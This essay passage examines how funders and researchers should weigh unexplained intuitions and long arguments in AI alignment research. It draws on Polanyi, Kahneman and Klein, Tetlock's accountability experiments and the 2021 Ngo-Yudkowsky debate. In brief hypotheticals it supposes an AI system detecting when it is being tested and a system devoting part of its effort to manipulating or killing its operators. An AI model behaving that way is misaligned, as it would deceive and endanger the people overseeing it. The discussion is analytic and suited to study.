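The friend says he can't explain, but people say this in several different situations. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of the strongest one. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even be completely wrong about how she does it. People recognize a friend's face at a glance, though any description they could give would fit millions of others. His book *The Tacit Dimension* puts the point as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

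Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to a whole by relying on parts they aren't attending to. A batter who looks at his bat instead of the ball will miss. This partly supports Kulveit's claim that experts do worse when they have to explain themselves. But Polanyi also thought that people understand a whole better after taking it apart, provided they put it back together. A researcher who spends an afternoon working out why she distrusts a graph may be worse at reading graphs that day but better at it a month later.

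Polanyi's examples help to separate three grades of unstated knowledge.

- **It cannot be stated.** The person couldn't put it into words that would give a listener the same ability, even with unlimited time and an excellent interviewer. Polanyi notes that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but a learner still has to discover the knack of coordinating them. In an experiment he cites, people learned to stop an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.
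- **It has not been stated.** The person relies on cues that she could describe if she knew what they were. In other experiments Polanyi cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Anyone who knew which syllables came before the shocks could have told them.
- **It would cost too much to state.** The person could write it out, but this would take weeks, break a confidence, or require a reader to learn a lot of background first. A commenter on Kulveit's post quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who imagines a world in which the best opportunities rest on "half a lifetime's worth of observations, many of which would be impolite to publish".

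Someone who wants to end an argument will be tempted to claim that her knowledge can't be stated, because then nobody can blame her for not stating it. She may also sincerely believe it and be wrong. Kulveit writes that some of the main cruxes in alignment are beyond the current limits of legible reasoning, which leaves open how many of these cruxes people could state if they tried harder.

The grantmaker should respond to each case differently. If the researcher can't state what she knows, he can only test how well she performs. If she just hasn't stated it, he could ask her which of two similar experiments she would run, then change one detail at a time until her answer changes. Interviewers use more thorough methods of this kind, called cognitive task analysis, to draw out what experts know. If explaining it all would take too much work, he could pick three of her 60 experiments at random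 and ask her to explain only those, since someone who really has half a lifetime of observations should be able to produce a few on request.

### When to trust an intuition

An applicant with no knowledge could also claim to know things she can't put into words. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers a way to judge such claims without hearing any reasons. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they saw no problem. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed.

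Both accept the definition of intuition as recognition given by Herbert Simon, who studied chess players. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Chess masters recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns this way. If so, an expert can acquire reliable intuition only under two conditions. Her environment must be regular, so that the same cues tend to precede the same outcomes, and she must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

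An expert can meet both conditions without being able to name any of the cues they rely on. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later identified the cues. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

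By contrast, Kahneman and Klein would give little weight to a trader's feeling about a stock, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it. They also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which highly educated experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Those experts presumably could give plenty of reasons for their forecasts. Where intuition is unreliable, explicit argument can be unreliable too, so a grantmaker can't solve the problem just by requiring a written argument.

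Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Something milder could happen in alignment research. If a famous researcher has a hunch that a topic is promising, funders and students move into it, and the resulting papers seem to confirm the hunch. The researcher with the 12 successful hunches could have the same problem if people built on those results because they liked her or because her topic had become fashionable.

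Experts can't use their confidence to tell good intuitions from bad ones. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. He and Klein conclude that nothing in the experience of having an intuition shows that it is correct. People also become more confident when their information is consistent, even if all of it is flimsy. This is a particular danger in a small field whose members read the same writers.

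The same expert may have excellent intuitions about one task and useless ones about another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein also describe a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise in chess masters, mathematicians and livestock judges, and poor performance in stockbrokers, college admissions officers and people who select staff. A grantmaker's work is much like an admissions officer's, so he has no reason to trust his feeling about an applicant more than a researcher trusts hers about an experiment.

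### Four kinds of judgment in alignment research

The question of whether an alignment researcher has good intuitions is therefore too broad. In *My Research Process* (2025), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compares research taste to a neural network that starts out bad and needs a lot of data. He divides taste into kinds according to how fast the data arrives. A researcher debugging code or reading a graph usually finds out within minutes or days whether she was right, but one who has chosen a research problem may wait months or years.

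| Judgment | Regular environment? | Feedback | Weight to give an unexplained hunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the bug in an experiment is | Yes, since code fails in similar ways again and again | Minutes to days, thousands of times | A lot |
| Which experiment to run next | Mostly, within one kind of model | Often hours to days for a result, longer to learn whether it mattered | A fair amount, from someone with a record on similar models |
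| Which agenda to pursue | Partly, and the field keeps changing | Months to years, perhaps ten times in a career | Little, unless other evidence supports it |
| Whether a method will hold for far more capable systems | Unknown | None yet | Very little, beyond a reason to investigate |

The researcher who has worked with small networks for three years has probably met both conditions for debugging and is close to meeting them for choosing experiments. If she says a result looks wrong but can't say why, her colleagues should check it. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of true expertise.

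Predicting results is harder than it feels, even in a researcher's own specialty. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 researchers descriptions of pairs of competing ideas and asked which idea in each pair had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Alignment was one of the five topics. Five people judged each of the 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes a pair, and most of them had published on the topic. The majority was right about 22 pairs, slightly fewer than the 22.5 expected from guessing. Counting only the best scorer on each topic, picked after the scores were known, raised the total to 27.

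Individual researchers sided with their group's majority 75 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared sense of what works, because five people tossing coins would land on the majority side 69 percent of the time, since each toss counts toward the majority. Wen and colleagues also report that the experts often chose the more mathematical of two ideas when it was the worse one.

The result doesn't show that research taste is an illusion. With 45 pairs, the true success rate of such a majority could easily be anywhere from 35 to 63 percent. Wen and colleagues chose difficult pairs, and the experts were reading summaries of other people's ideas, whereas the researcher with the small networks was choosing among experiments she knew well. But a grantmaker reading a hundred proposals is in much the same position as those experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success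 Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that such outcomes are very hard to predict but assumes that researchers "routinely form useful intuitions" about them, an assumption that the test by Wen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

The outcomes aren't random, however. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs, telling it only which idea had won. With the help of a program that searched for related papers, it got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right, and 77 percent of a full set of 1,585. When they instead trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored 48 percent, no better than chance. Their explanation is that the untrained model was near chance, so the reasoning it produced for its own training was probably bad. The result therefore resembles Kulveit's argument but may not support it. The experiment shows that a system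 can learn to predict research results without being trained on reasons, and that training on bad reasons doesn't help, though training on good ones might.

Kahneman and Klein would not be surprised that a statistical method found regularities that experienced people had missed, since this often happens when cues are weak. But such a method needs many similar past cases with measurable results, and nobody has a set of 6,000 alignment agendas labeled by whether each one made advanced AI safer.

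A researcher who changes agenda every three years will choose about ten agendas in a 30-year career, and the tenth may concern models that have little in common with the ones she started on. Nanda thinks experienced researchers often have fantastic intuitions, and says his own recommendations have a decent hit rate. He also warns that people usually become convinced of their ideas long before they are right about them. He thinks some of that conviction is useful because it keeps people going through setbacks, but a funder doesn't benefit from it in the same way and has to pay for the work it sustains.

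Nobody has had any practice with systems far more capable than today's. Researchers can practice on a smaller version of the question by predicting whether a method that works on one model will work on a model ten times larger. Their record would be some evidence of their judgment, but it might not carry over to a model that can detect when people are testing it. Kahneman and Klein mention skilled firefighters facing a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters had never had a chance to learn what such a building would do.

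Kulveit's main example is a judgment of this last kind. He thinks that the disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI often comes down to taste, and that a newcomer reading them is like a beginner watching two Go masters disagree about a position. A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* answered that Go masters have trained their intuitions by losing many games, and have won enough that a beginner can check that they are masters. The commenter asked how anyone could check a gut feeling about AI safety, and thought that turning it into arguments or testable predictions, though hard, was one of the few ways available. The reply was that people can look at a thinker's past research and arguments, and that Yudkowsky was among the first to make many good arguments about AI. But that record is a reason to trust him to produce more explicit arguments, and only a weak reason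 to trust a feeling he can't turn into one.

### A concern that survives every rebuttal

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes a harder case in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When he talks to people about reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in having children, they object that it is eugenics, that it will increase inequality, or that parents will put pressure on their children. He thinks each objection points to a legitimate concern. But when people admit that their objection doesn't make sense, they stay uncomfortable until they think of another one.

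Benson-Tilsen sees three possible explanations. The person may be set on opposing the idea whatever anyone says. She may have a good and true intuition that she hasn't yet made explicit. Or she may be deferring to other people's disapproval without having thought about the idea herself, and making up reasons because she would be embarrassed to admit it. He often suspects the last, though he argues for reprogenetics and so has a motive to think his opponents have no reasons of their own. He also thinks it is usually correct to defer to society on a moral question one hasn't studied. He objects only to hiding the deference, because other people then count a borrowed opinion as an independent one.

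One commenter added a fourth explanation, that a person might sensibly refuse to be moved by any clever new argument about human reproduction, even one she can't fault, because such arguments have led experts in ethics into regrettable actions before. The commenter compared her to the comic strip character Charlie Brown, whose friend Lucy always pulls the football away as he runs up to kick it. He would be right not to try again even if someone showed him a formal proof that she won't pull it away this time.

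When people asked Benson-Tilsen in about 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, he told them how it would help explain what kinds of AI are possible. He still considers that answer true and useful, but he now wishes he had said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some math. Kulveit is right that a stated argument may not be the crux, but here the unstated reason was mostly another person's opinion. Kulveit's third conversation would have revealed this, because a person who has to say what trained her intuition may realize that it was her friends.

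Suppose a safety researcher objects to a new monitoring tool. She says the monitor is too similar to the model it watches, and the engineers show her that it isn't. She says the test attacks were too easy, so they run harder ones, and the tool passes. She is still uneasy. Her colleagues have several options besides overruling her or obeying her.

They can change the case and see whether her unease changes too. If she is reacting to something in the tool's design, some changes should make her more comfortable and others less. If she dislikes every version equally, she may object to monitoring in general. They can also show her designs without saying who made them or who approves of them, because an opinion she borrowed from other people should weaken when she can't tell what they think.

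The safety researcher's colleagues can show her the same design twice, a month apart and described in different words. Kahneman and Klein regard inconsistency as a major weakness of human judgment, and describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Simple formulas that imitated each clinician almost always diagnosed better than the clinician did, because a formula gives the same answer every time it is given the same case. If the researcher contradicts herself, her colleagues have learned that her unease is mostly noise. They learn less if she is consistent, because she could be consistently prejudiced.

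The best test uses past cases and doesn't require her to give reasons. Suppose her colleagues find 20 old monitoring experiments that she has never seen, half of which failed under later attacks. They ask her to mark the failures without telling her the results or how many failed. Suppose also that three in ten people with this sort of persistent unease are tracking something real and would get 75 percent of such cases right, while the other seven would be guessing. Someone with the skill has about a 62 percent chance of getting 15 or more right, compared with about 2 percent for someone who is guessing. If she gets 15 or more right, the probability that she is tracking something real rises from 30 percent to about 93 percent. If she gets fewer, it falls to about 14 percent.

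Her colleagues could not run this test if she were uneasy about how the tool will work on a far more capable model. She can at least say what kind of opinion she has. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen's follow-up, suggests saying that she has a stance, hasn't examined it much, and might be going along with the accepted view or might have an intuition she hasn't made explicit. He thinks people who have said this can look for reasons more honestly, because they no longer have to either find one or change their minds. A commenter on his first post similarly proposed that a person can say she believes a conclusion because of something that is hard to discuss, and then separately offer the best argument she can think of. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should usually give both. Her colleagues can then refute the argument without expecting her to give up the conclusion, and she doesn't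 have to pretend that the argument convinced her.

Someone relying on another person's judgment can state cruxes about that person. Benson-Tilsen says that he couldn't follow a technical argument about whether covid leaked from a laboratory, but that he would stop trusting an expert who made visible errors on important points or had often given plausible arguments that later proved wrong. Such cruxes work only if the expert's record comes from the kind of task at hand. In the comments, Wei Dai argued that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background to AI risk and that people had mistakenly trusted him to choose the strategy as well. Benson-Tilsen replied that skill at explaining the background is strong evidence of skill at choosing a strategy. Kahneman and Klein's work supports Dai's caution, because they expect a person's expertise to be uneven across tasks and think that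 both experts and observers have trouble recognizing its limits.

The engineers still have to decide how much to do about a concern that nobody can explain or test. If two days of extra attacks on the tool might reveal what is bothering her, they should probably run them, even if they think she has only a 14 percent chance of being right. But if she wants them to abandon a year's work, they can reasonably ask for stronger evidence than her feeling.

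## Inferential distance: arguments that need many unshared steps

Suppose the uneasy safety researcher has a complete argument against the monitoring tool, but her colleagues would need a month of reading to follow it. Her problem is inferential distance, the number of unshared background steps between what a speaker takes for granted and what a listener does. This differs from tacit knowledge because she could write out every step. She can close the distance by teaching her colleagues the background, but they may not want to spend the time.

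*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned to revere simple theories from the history of science between Newton and Einstein. Someone without that education finds the argument only mildly interesting, but notices that the biologist treats it as decisive. Because both expected one step to be enough, the listener concludes that the biologist is infatuated with her own ideas, and she concludes that the listener is an idiot.

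Yudkowsky traced the mistake to how early humans lived. In a band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers with no writing, everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. Anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or a fool. Yudkowsky thinks people still expect explanations to be short, even though a modern science can be a hundred steps from common knowledge.

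He offered no experiments to support this history, and a simpler explanation may be enough. In another essay, *Illusion of Transparency*, he pointed out that writers know what they mean by their words and so expect readers to know it too. People who can't set aside what they know will explain too little, regardless of how their ancestors lived. His advice makes sense under either explanation. He recommended starting from what the audience already accepts, which usually means going back two or more steps when one seems enough.

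A listener's reply can hide a failure to understand. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Double Illusion of Transparency*, a speaker may read her own meaning into the reply and mistake a rephrasing for understanding. If the listener also thinks he has understood, neither has a reason to continue the explanation.

For example, a researcher might tell a grantmaker that training pushes a network toward high scores. "So it's trying to get a good score," the grantmaker says, and she agrees. She means that training has strengthened whatever habits scored well, but he now believes that the network has a goal and that the goal is the score. She could discover the misunderstanding by asking him what the network would do if scoring stopped. He would expect it to stop making an effort, while she would expect the habits to continue.

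### The arithmetic of a long argument

If a listener has a 0.9 chance of grasping each step of an argument and needs all of them, he has a 35 percent chance of following ten steps (0.9^10) and a 12 percent chance of following twenty. A speaker who judges her explanation by how well each step goes will greatly overestimate the chance that he follows the whole argument.

This model assumes that the steps are independent, that the listener gets one try at each, and that all listeners are alike. Changing any of these assumptions makes a large difference.

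| Assumption about a twenty-step argument | Chance that the listener follows all of it |
|---|---|
| One try at each step, 0.9 each time | 12% |
| A second, independent try at any step he misses | 82% |
| Ten of the steps are the same idea in new settings, so that he gets all ten or none | 31% |
| Half the listeners know the subject (0.99 a step) and half don't (0.81) | 42% on average: 82% for the first half, 1% for the second |

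Questions and repetition help a great deal, but only if somebody notices which step failed. The double illusion of transparency makes this harder, because the speaker and the listener both wrongly believe that the listener has understood. More also depends on some steps than on others. Acton (2017), in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, draws beliefs as a network. In his simplified version, beliefs B and C depend on A, and four more beliefs depend on B or C. A listener who misses a belief at the edge loses only that belief, but one who misses A can't properly understand any of the other six, so a teacher with only ten minutes should spend them checking A.

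The same multiplication applies to whether the argument is sound. If each of twenty independent steps is 90 percent likely to be correct, the argument has a 12 percent chance of being sound. Someone who hears that a conclusion needs twenty steps therefore has two reasons to hesitate. He may not know enough to follow the argument, and the speaker has had twenty chances to make a mistake. More teaching can give him the knowledge he lacks, but it will expose her mistakes only if he checks the steps as he learns them.

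### Understanding without agreeing

A speaker who blames inferential distance is predicting that people who do the reading will come to understand her claim. Her colleagues can test this by asking a few people to do the reading, restate the argument in words she accepts, and apply it to a case she hasn't discussed. If careful readers can't restate and apply the argument after a month, she may be a poor teacher, or the argument may have a gap she hasn't noticed.

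People can understand an argument and still disagree with it. In the eight-week forecasting experiment on AI risk, the skeptics and the concerned participants could list each other's best arguments well, but they barely changed their forecasts. Inferential distance can't explain much of a disagreement that remains after both sides understand each other's arguments, though it might explain some of it if the participants had learned the arguments only as slogans.

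Agreement among people who finish the reading isn't strong evidence that the argument is right. Most of those who disliked the first chapter stopped, and those who continued have spent months among people who believe the conclusion. The best test would use readers who are paid to finish, whether or not they find the argument convincing.

### Yudkowsky and Ngo in 2021

Ngo and Yudkowsky held the field's best-documented argument across a large inferential distance. They debated by text on Discord in September 2021, in sessions of several hours moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI, and MIRI published the transcripts. They agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI system would be very difficult, but disagreed about whether people would need to align such a system.

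Yudkowsky expected that once a few groups could build artificial general intelligence, they would have between three months and two years before others built systems that destroyed the world. He thought somebody would have to use an AI system to prevent that, through what he called a pivotal act. Any system capable of such an act would have to search through possible actions for ones that led to the right result. He called this kind of search consequentialism, which here does not mean the ethical theory. He thought a search powerful enough to design microscopic machines would also be close to finding ways to kill its operators. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which he said would also make it able to drive blue cars, whether or not its developers wanted that.

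Ngo thought AI systems might become far better than people at understanding the world well before they became good at pursuing goals. He argued that humans seek power partly because evolution rewarded it, and that a system trained to answer scientific questions would have a different history. He pointed to GPT-3, then a leading language model, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of goals. People might use such systems to solve alignment before anyone built dangerous ones. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research was one of the worst tasks to hand to an AI, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

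Ngo asked Yudkowsky to explain what theorem-proving, science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said he had rarely managed to explain this to anyone. He compared his listeners to inventors of perpetual motion machines. When he talked them out of one design, they came back with another, eventually one so complicated that they could no longer follow the refutation. He thought his listeners needed to do exercises until they saw the same structure everywhere, just as a child has to add up apples and then money before seeing that the order of addition never matters. He retold Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that a certain kind of material polarizes reflected light, but hadn't realized that water was such a material.

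Yudkowsky didn't know which exercises to set, though. He believed he had needed fewer than most people because of a particular mathematical talent. By his account, the idea became clear to him only when a time machine in a story he was writing gave him a third example, after human intelligence and evolution. His knowledge was therefore partly tacit. The explanation would be long, and he was still working out what it should include.

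One attempt to bridge the inferential distance partly worked. Ngo asked why a system couldn't produce plans without being consequentialist about which plans it produced. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking for water that wasn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome, whoever or whatever finds it. Ngo said this was a good example of what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain, then asked a better question, about a system that made plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but said anyone could make it dangerous by describing the real world to it as the hypothetical. Ngo felt they were getting closer, though he still thought training might produce a system that spent 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that the operators would die if a system designing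 such machines spent 1 percent of its time on how to kill them.

### What Ngo asked for instead

Ngo offered to switch from "skeptical-discussion-mode" to "learning-mode", to summarize Yudkowsky's position, and to compare predictions about the next few years of AI. He also asked how Yudkowsky had come to his belief. In a later session that month, he asked for a list of the theory's successful predictions, which wouldn't require him to absorb the theory first.

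In expected utility theory, an agent chooses by weighing how much it wants each outcome against how likely that outcome is. Someone who violates the theory can lose out through a series of trades. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person trades five apples for an item, the item for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples, and so ends up with one fewer apple. Yudkowsky expected training to remove such self-defeating behavior from AI systems and leave them more coherent and more powerful. As an exercise, he suggested taking an agent whose choices seemed to violate the theory and working out how to drain its money, and doing this a few dozen times.

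When Ngo asked what the theory had predicted, Yudkowsky said that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. Ngo objected that everyone knew this already, and that people easily overrate a theory that fits facts they have already seen. Yudkowsky answered that obvious predictions are still predictions. He would have loved surprising ones too, but the only general optimizers anyone had observed were natural selection and humans, so he went ahead without them and lowered his confidence. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was ignoring a major warning sign and denying that such signs exist.

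They continued the argument in a written exchange, reprinted at the start of a conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky compared Ngo's request to asking Newton to prove that calculus was powerful by showing a valuable object it had produced. In his view, Ngo should have asked how anyone knows that real AI systems will resemble the abstraction. Yudkowsky was right that mathematics and physical theories need different kinds of support. But his forecast of extinction depends on whether real AI systems will resemble the abstraction, which is an empirical question, so a skeptic can still ask him for evidence.

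Ngo replied that he first had to ask whether the abstraction made sense at all. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo couldn't tell whether the idea was precise enough to imply anything, much as he couldn't if the investor George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of "reflexivity". A full explanation from Yudkowsky would be the most reliable remedy, but it was so hard to give that Ngo treated predictions as a "backup plan".

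After the later September session, Ngo wrote that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much, perhaps because he hadn't yet taken the time to absorb them. He expected to move somewhat toward Yudkowsky's position, but probably not most of the way. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview from the following March, he was still hoping for a more precise theory of intelligence, and compared it to the concept of energy. He may have doubted that Yudkowsky had such a theory more than he doubted that one was possible.

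Ngo's summaries of Yudkowsky's views are the closest thing in the transcripts to a test of understanding, and Yudkowsky corrected them repeatedly. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky wanted a statement about the current course, because he was describing a difficulty and not a certainty. He also wanted consequentialism called "a" core concept rather than "the" core concept. He complained that people took whatever he was explaining to be his central idea, when he was explaining it only because they had gotten stuck there. The distance also ran the other way. Only Ngo was trying to write summaries, and when he asked for one in return, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could give one that wasn't a caricature.

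Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had a similar experience when he drafted a summary for his newsletter and Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument". Shah asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's mind (in effect, whether it was a crux), or whether it was one of several independent arguments and losing it would hardly matter. The published version, recorded in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), uses the phrase "his argument in this dialogue".

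Yudkowsky also rejected a line in which Shah described him as calling one of Ngo's hopes plausible but unlikely. Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had listed something similar among the "more plausible" miracles. Shah is a careful expert and had the transcript, but he still had trouble restating Yudkowsky's view in a way Yudkowsky accepted, partly because of Yudkowsky's own wording.

In his draft, Shah strongly agreed that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger, yet he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought partial safeguards might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, that training might produce good enough goals without much effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks. More exercises on consequentialism might have changed his view of the safeguards, but he wouldn't have learned much about coordination from them. Jan Kulveit attributes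 many such disputes to taste, but Shah could list his disagreements.

### "You lack the background"

Anyone defending an idea can tell a critic to study it more and, if the critic still disagrees afterwards, say the critic hasn't studied it properly. Yudkowsky came close to this when Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one very abstract idea. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's impression might be what it feels like from the inside "to not get an abstraction". He may have been right, but someone whose abstraction was wrong could give the same reply.

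In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a stronger version of the claim. Yudkowsky said that learning specific facts about a subject had often changed his mind in a direction he could have predicted, and that people should be able to make such a change without waiting for the facts. Ngo gave a counterexample in which learning more had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off suddenly because human abilities had. Then he studied how humans came to differ from chimpanzees, and decided that a rapid change in culture, which AI training wouldn't repeat, had been part of the cause.

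Yudkowsky answered with other reasons to expect fast progress, such as the ease of adding more computing power. When Soares pressed him to clarify or withdraw the general claim, he said he didn't know how to make the argument fit what Ngo cared about. He added that he didn't want to share his specific ideas about how to build advanced AI, because publishing them would be harmful if they were right. This may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means critics can't examine them.

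Yudkowsky and Ngo had already agreed that ignorance can make abilities seem either too separate or too closely linked. Yudkowsky had said that people who don't know what proving theorems involves will imagine it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work will also lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind could both see and hear.

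Sometimes the critic does lack the background. Physicists are right to dismiss perpetual motion machines without finding the flaw in each design, but they can point to a long record of successful experiments, some of which any student can repeat. Yudkowsky accepted the difference, saying that he and Ngo wouldn't be having the debate if this were a matter of thermodynamics.

He also complained that critics demand predictions selectively, and asked whether Ngo had held Paul Christiano's more optimistic essay on the speed of AI progress to the same standard. This is a fair question to put to anyone who asks for reasons, because people need fewer steps to accept a conclusion they already like and may not notice how many they have skipped.

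A believer can show that she isn't using inferential distance to avoid criticism by saying in advance what the student should read, how they will both know that he has understood it, and what she will conclude if he still disagrees. She can also say what her theory rules out. Yudkowsky did some of this when he said he didn't think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending. Ngo found this useful, but nobody would want to run the experiment. Ngo proposed a safer test, which was whether a later language model could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that a model could do that by repeating points it had read, without being able to do science. Today's models can probably pass Ngo's test, but neither man would have to change his mind as a result.

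### Shorter explanations and longer ones

People who explain AI risk to outsiders still face the problem. A LessWrong post from May 2025 about briefing more than 70 lawmakers links to Yudkowsky's essay on inferential distance. A legislator with half an hour can't work through twenty steps, so a briefer will be tempted to replace most of them with a single easy one, that many experts are worried. The legislator may then support a good law, but he is relying on the experts' judgment and won't be able to tell when a new fact undermines it.

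In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a longer explanation for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A book has room to start many steps further back, but its authors can't see where a reader gets lost. Its reception is informative only when critics show what they have understood. A reviewer who misstates the argument and rejects it may have missed a step, but one who can restate it to the authors' satisfaction and say which step he rejects has answered the charge that he lacks the background.

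A grantmaker with a hundred applicants can't spend a month reading for each, since that would take more than eight years. For the few proposals where much depends on a long argument, he could pay a skeptical researcher from a neighboring field to do the reading. She would summarize the argument, have the applicant check the summary for accuracy, and report separately on whether she came to understand the argument and whether it convinced her. Applicants wouldn't be penalized for explaining slowly, but they couldn't blame inferential distance if she understood the argument and still rejected it.

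## What experiments on accountability show

An applicant who knows a skeptic will question her argument may think differently while working it out. Psychologists have studied this effect of accountability since the 1970s. In the most quoted definition, from a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, a person is accountable if she expects that she may have to defend her thoughts, feelings or actions to someone else.

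Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means answering for whether the judgment proved right. A grantmaker holds the researcher with the small networks accountable for process when he asks her to explain her choice of experiments. He would be holding her accountable for outcomes if he ignored her reasons and renewed her grant only when other people built on her results. The explicit-reasoning norm is mostly a demand for process accountability.

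### Conforming, self-criticism and defense

In Tetlock's theory, people want the approval of whoever they answer to and want to avoid mental effort. How they behave depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

- Someone who knows the audience's views, and hasn't committed herself, moves toward those views. This takes little effort and avoids an argument.
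- Someone who doesn't know the audience's views can't do this. She tries to anticipate objections from several sides, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.
- Someone who has already taken a position spends her effort on reasons why she was right. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested all three predictions in one experiment. The experimenters asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, the death penalty, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and tuition at the University of California. Some subjects expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another subject in a taped conversation. The experimenters told some of this second group nothing about the other person's views, and told the rest that the person was consistently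 liberal or consistently conservative.

The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks. Some subjects had five minutes to list their thoughts before they marked their opinions on a set of seven-point scales, while others marked the scales first.

Two coders then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A subject who wrote that capital punishment is barbaric, and couldn't see why anyone disagreed, scored 1. One torn between punishing disgusting crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a subject had to relate such considerations to each other, for example by saying when one should outweigh the other.

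| Person the subject expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts listed first | Complexity, opinions marked first | Opinion, thoughts listed first | Opinion, opinions marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

(Higher opinion scores are more liberal.)

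Among subjects who listed their thoughts first, those who expected to answer to a stranger with unknown views thought in the most complex way. Among subjects who had already marked their opinions, expecting to answer to such a stranger had the opposite effect, and complexity fell from 1.64 to 1.39. These subjects had committed themselves only slightly, by ticking some scales that their partner would see. Subjects who ticked the scales but expected to answer to nobody showed no such drop, so people became defensive only when they had both a commitment and an audience.

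The experimenters had expected subjects to conform to the audience's view automatically, whatever the order of events, but only those who listed their thoughts first did so. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that these subjects had tried to see the issue as their partner would, and had partly persuaded themselves. If that is right, an applicant who ends up agreeing with her grantmaker may be sincere, because she has imagined his reasons and found some of them good.

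The experiment is a limited guide to good judgment, because complex thoughts aren't necessarily accurate and nobody could score these opinions as right or wrong. The differences in complexity were also all under one point on a seven-point scale. Most subjects leaned liberal. Liberals who expected a conservative partner criticized themselves less than conservatives who expected a liberal one, perhaps because the liberals knew that most people around them agreed with them.

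Timing also mattered in an experiment Tetlock published in 1983. Subjects who knew they would have to justify their verdict were less swayed by whatever evidence they read first, but only if they knew this before they started reading. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock recommended telling people, before they see the evidence or commit to a view, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know.

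In 1979, Frederick Fox and Barry Staw studied nearly the opposite arrangement. In their business simulation, people put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board of directors. A researcher is in a similar position if their salary depends on persuading a doubtful funder that last year's project was a good idea.

### Explaining a judgment or being scored on it

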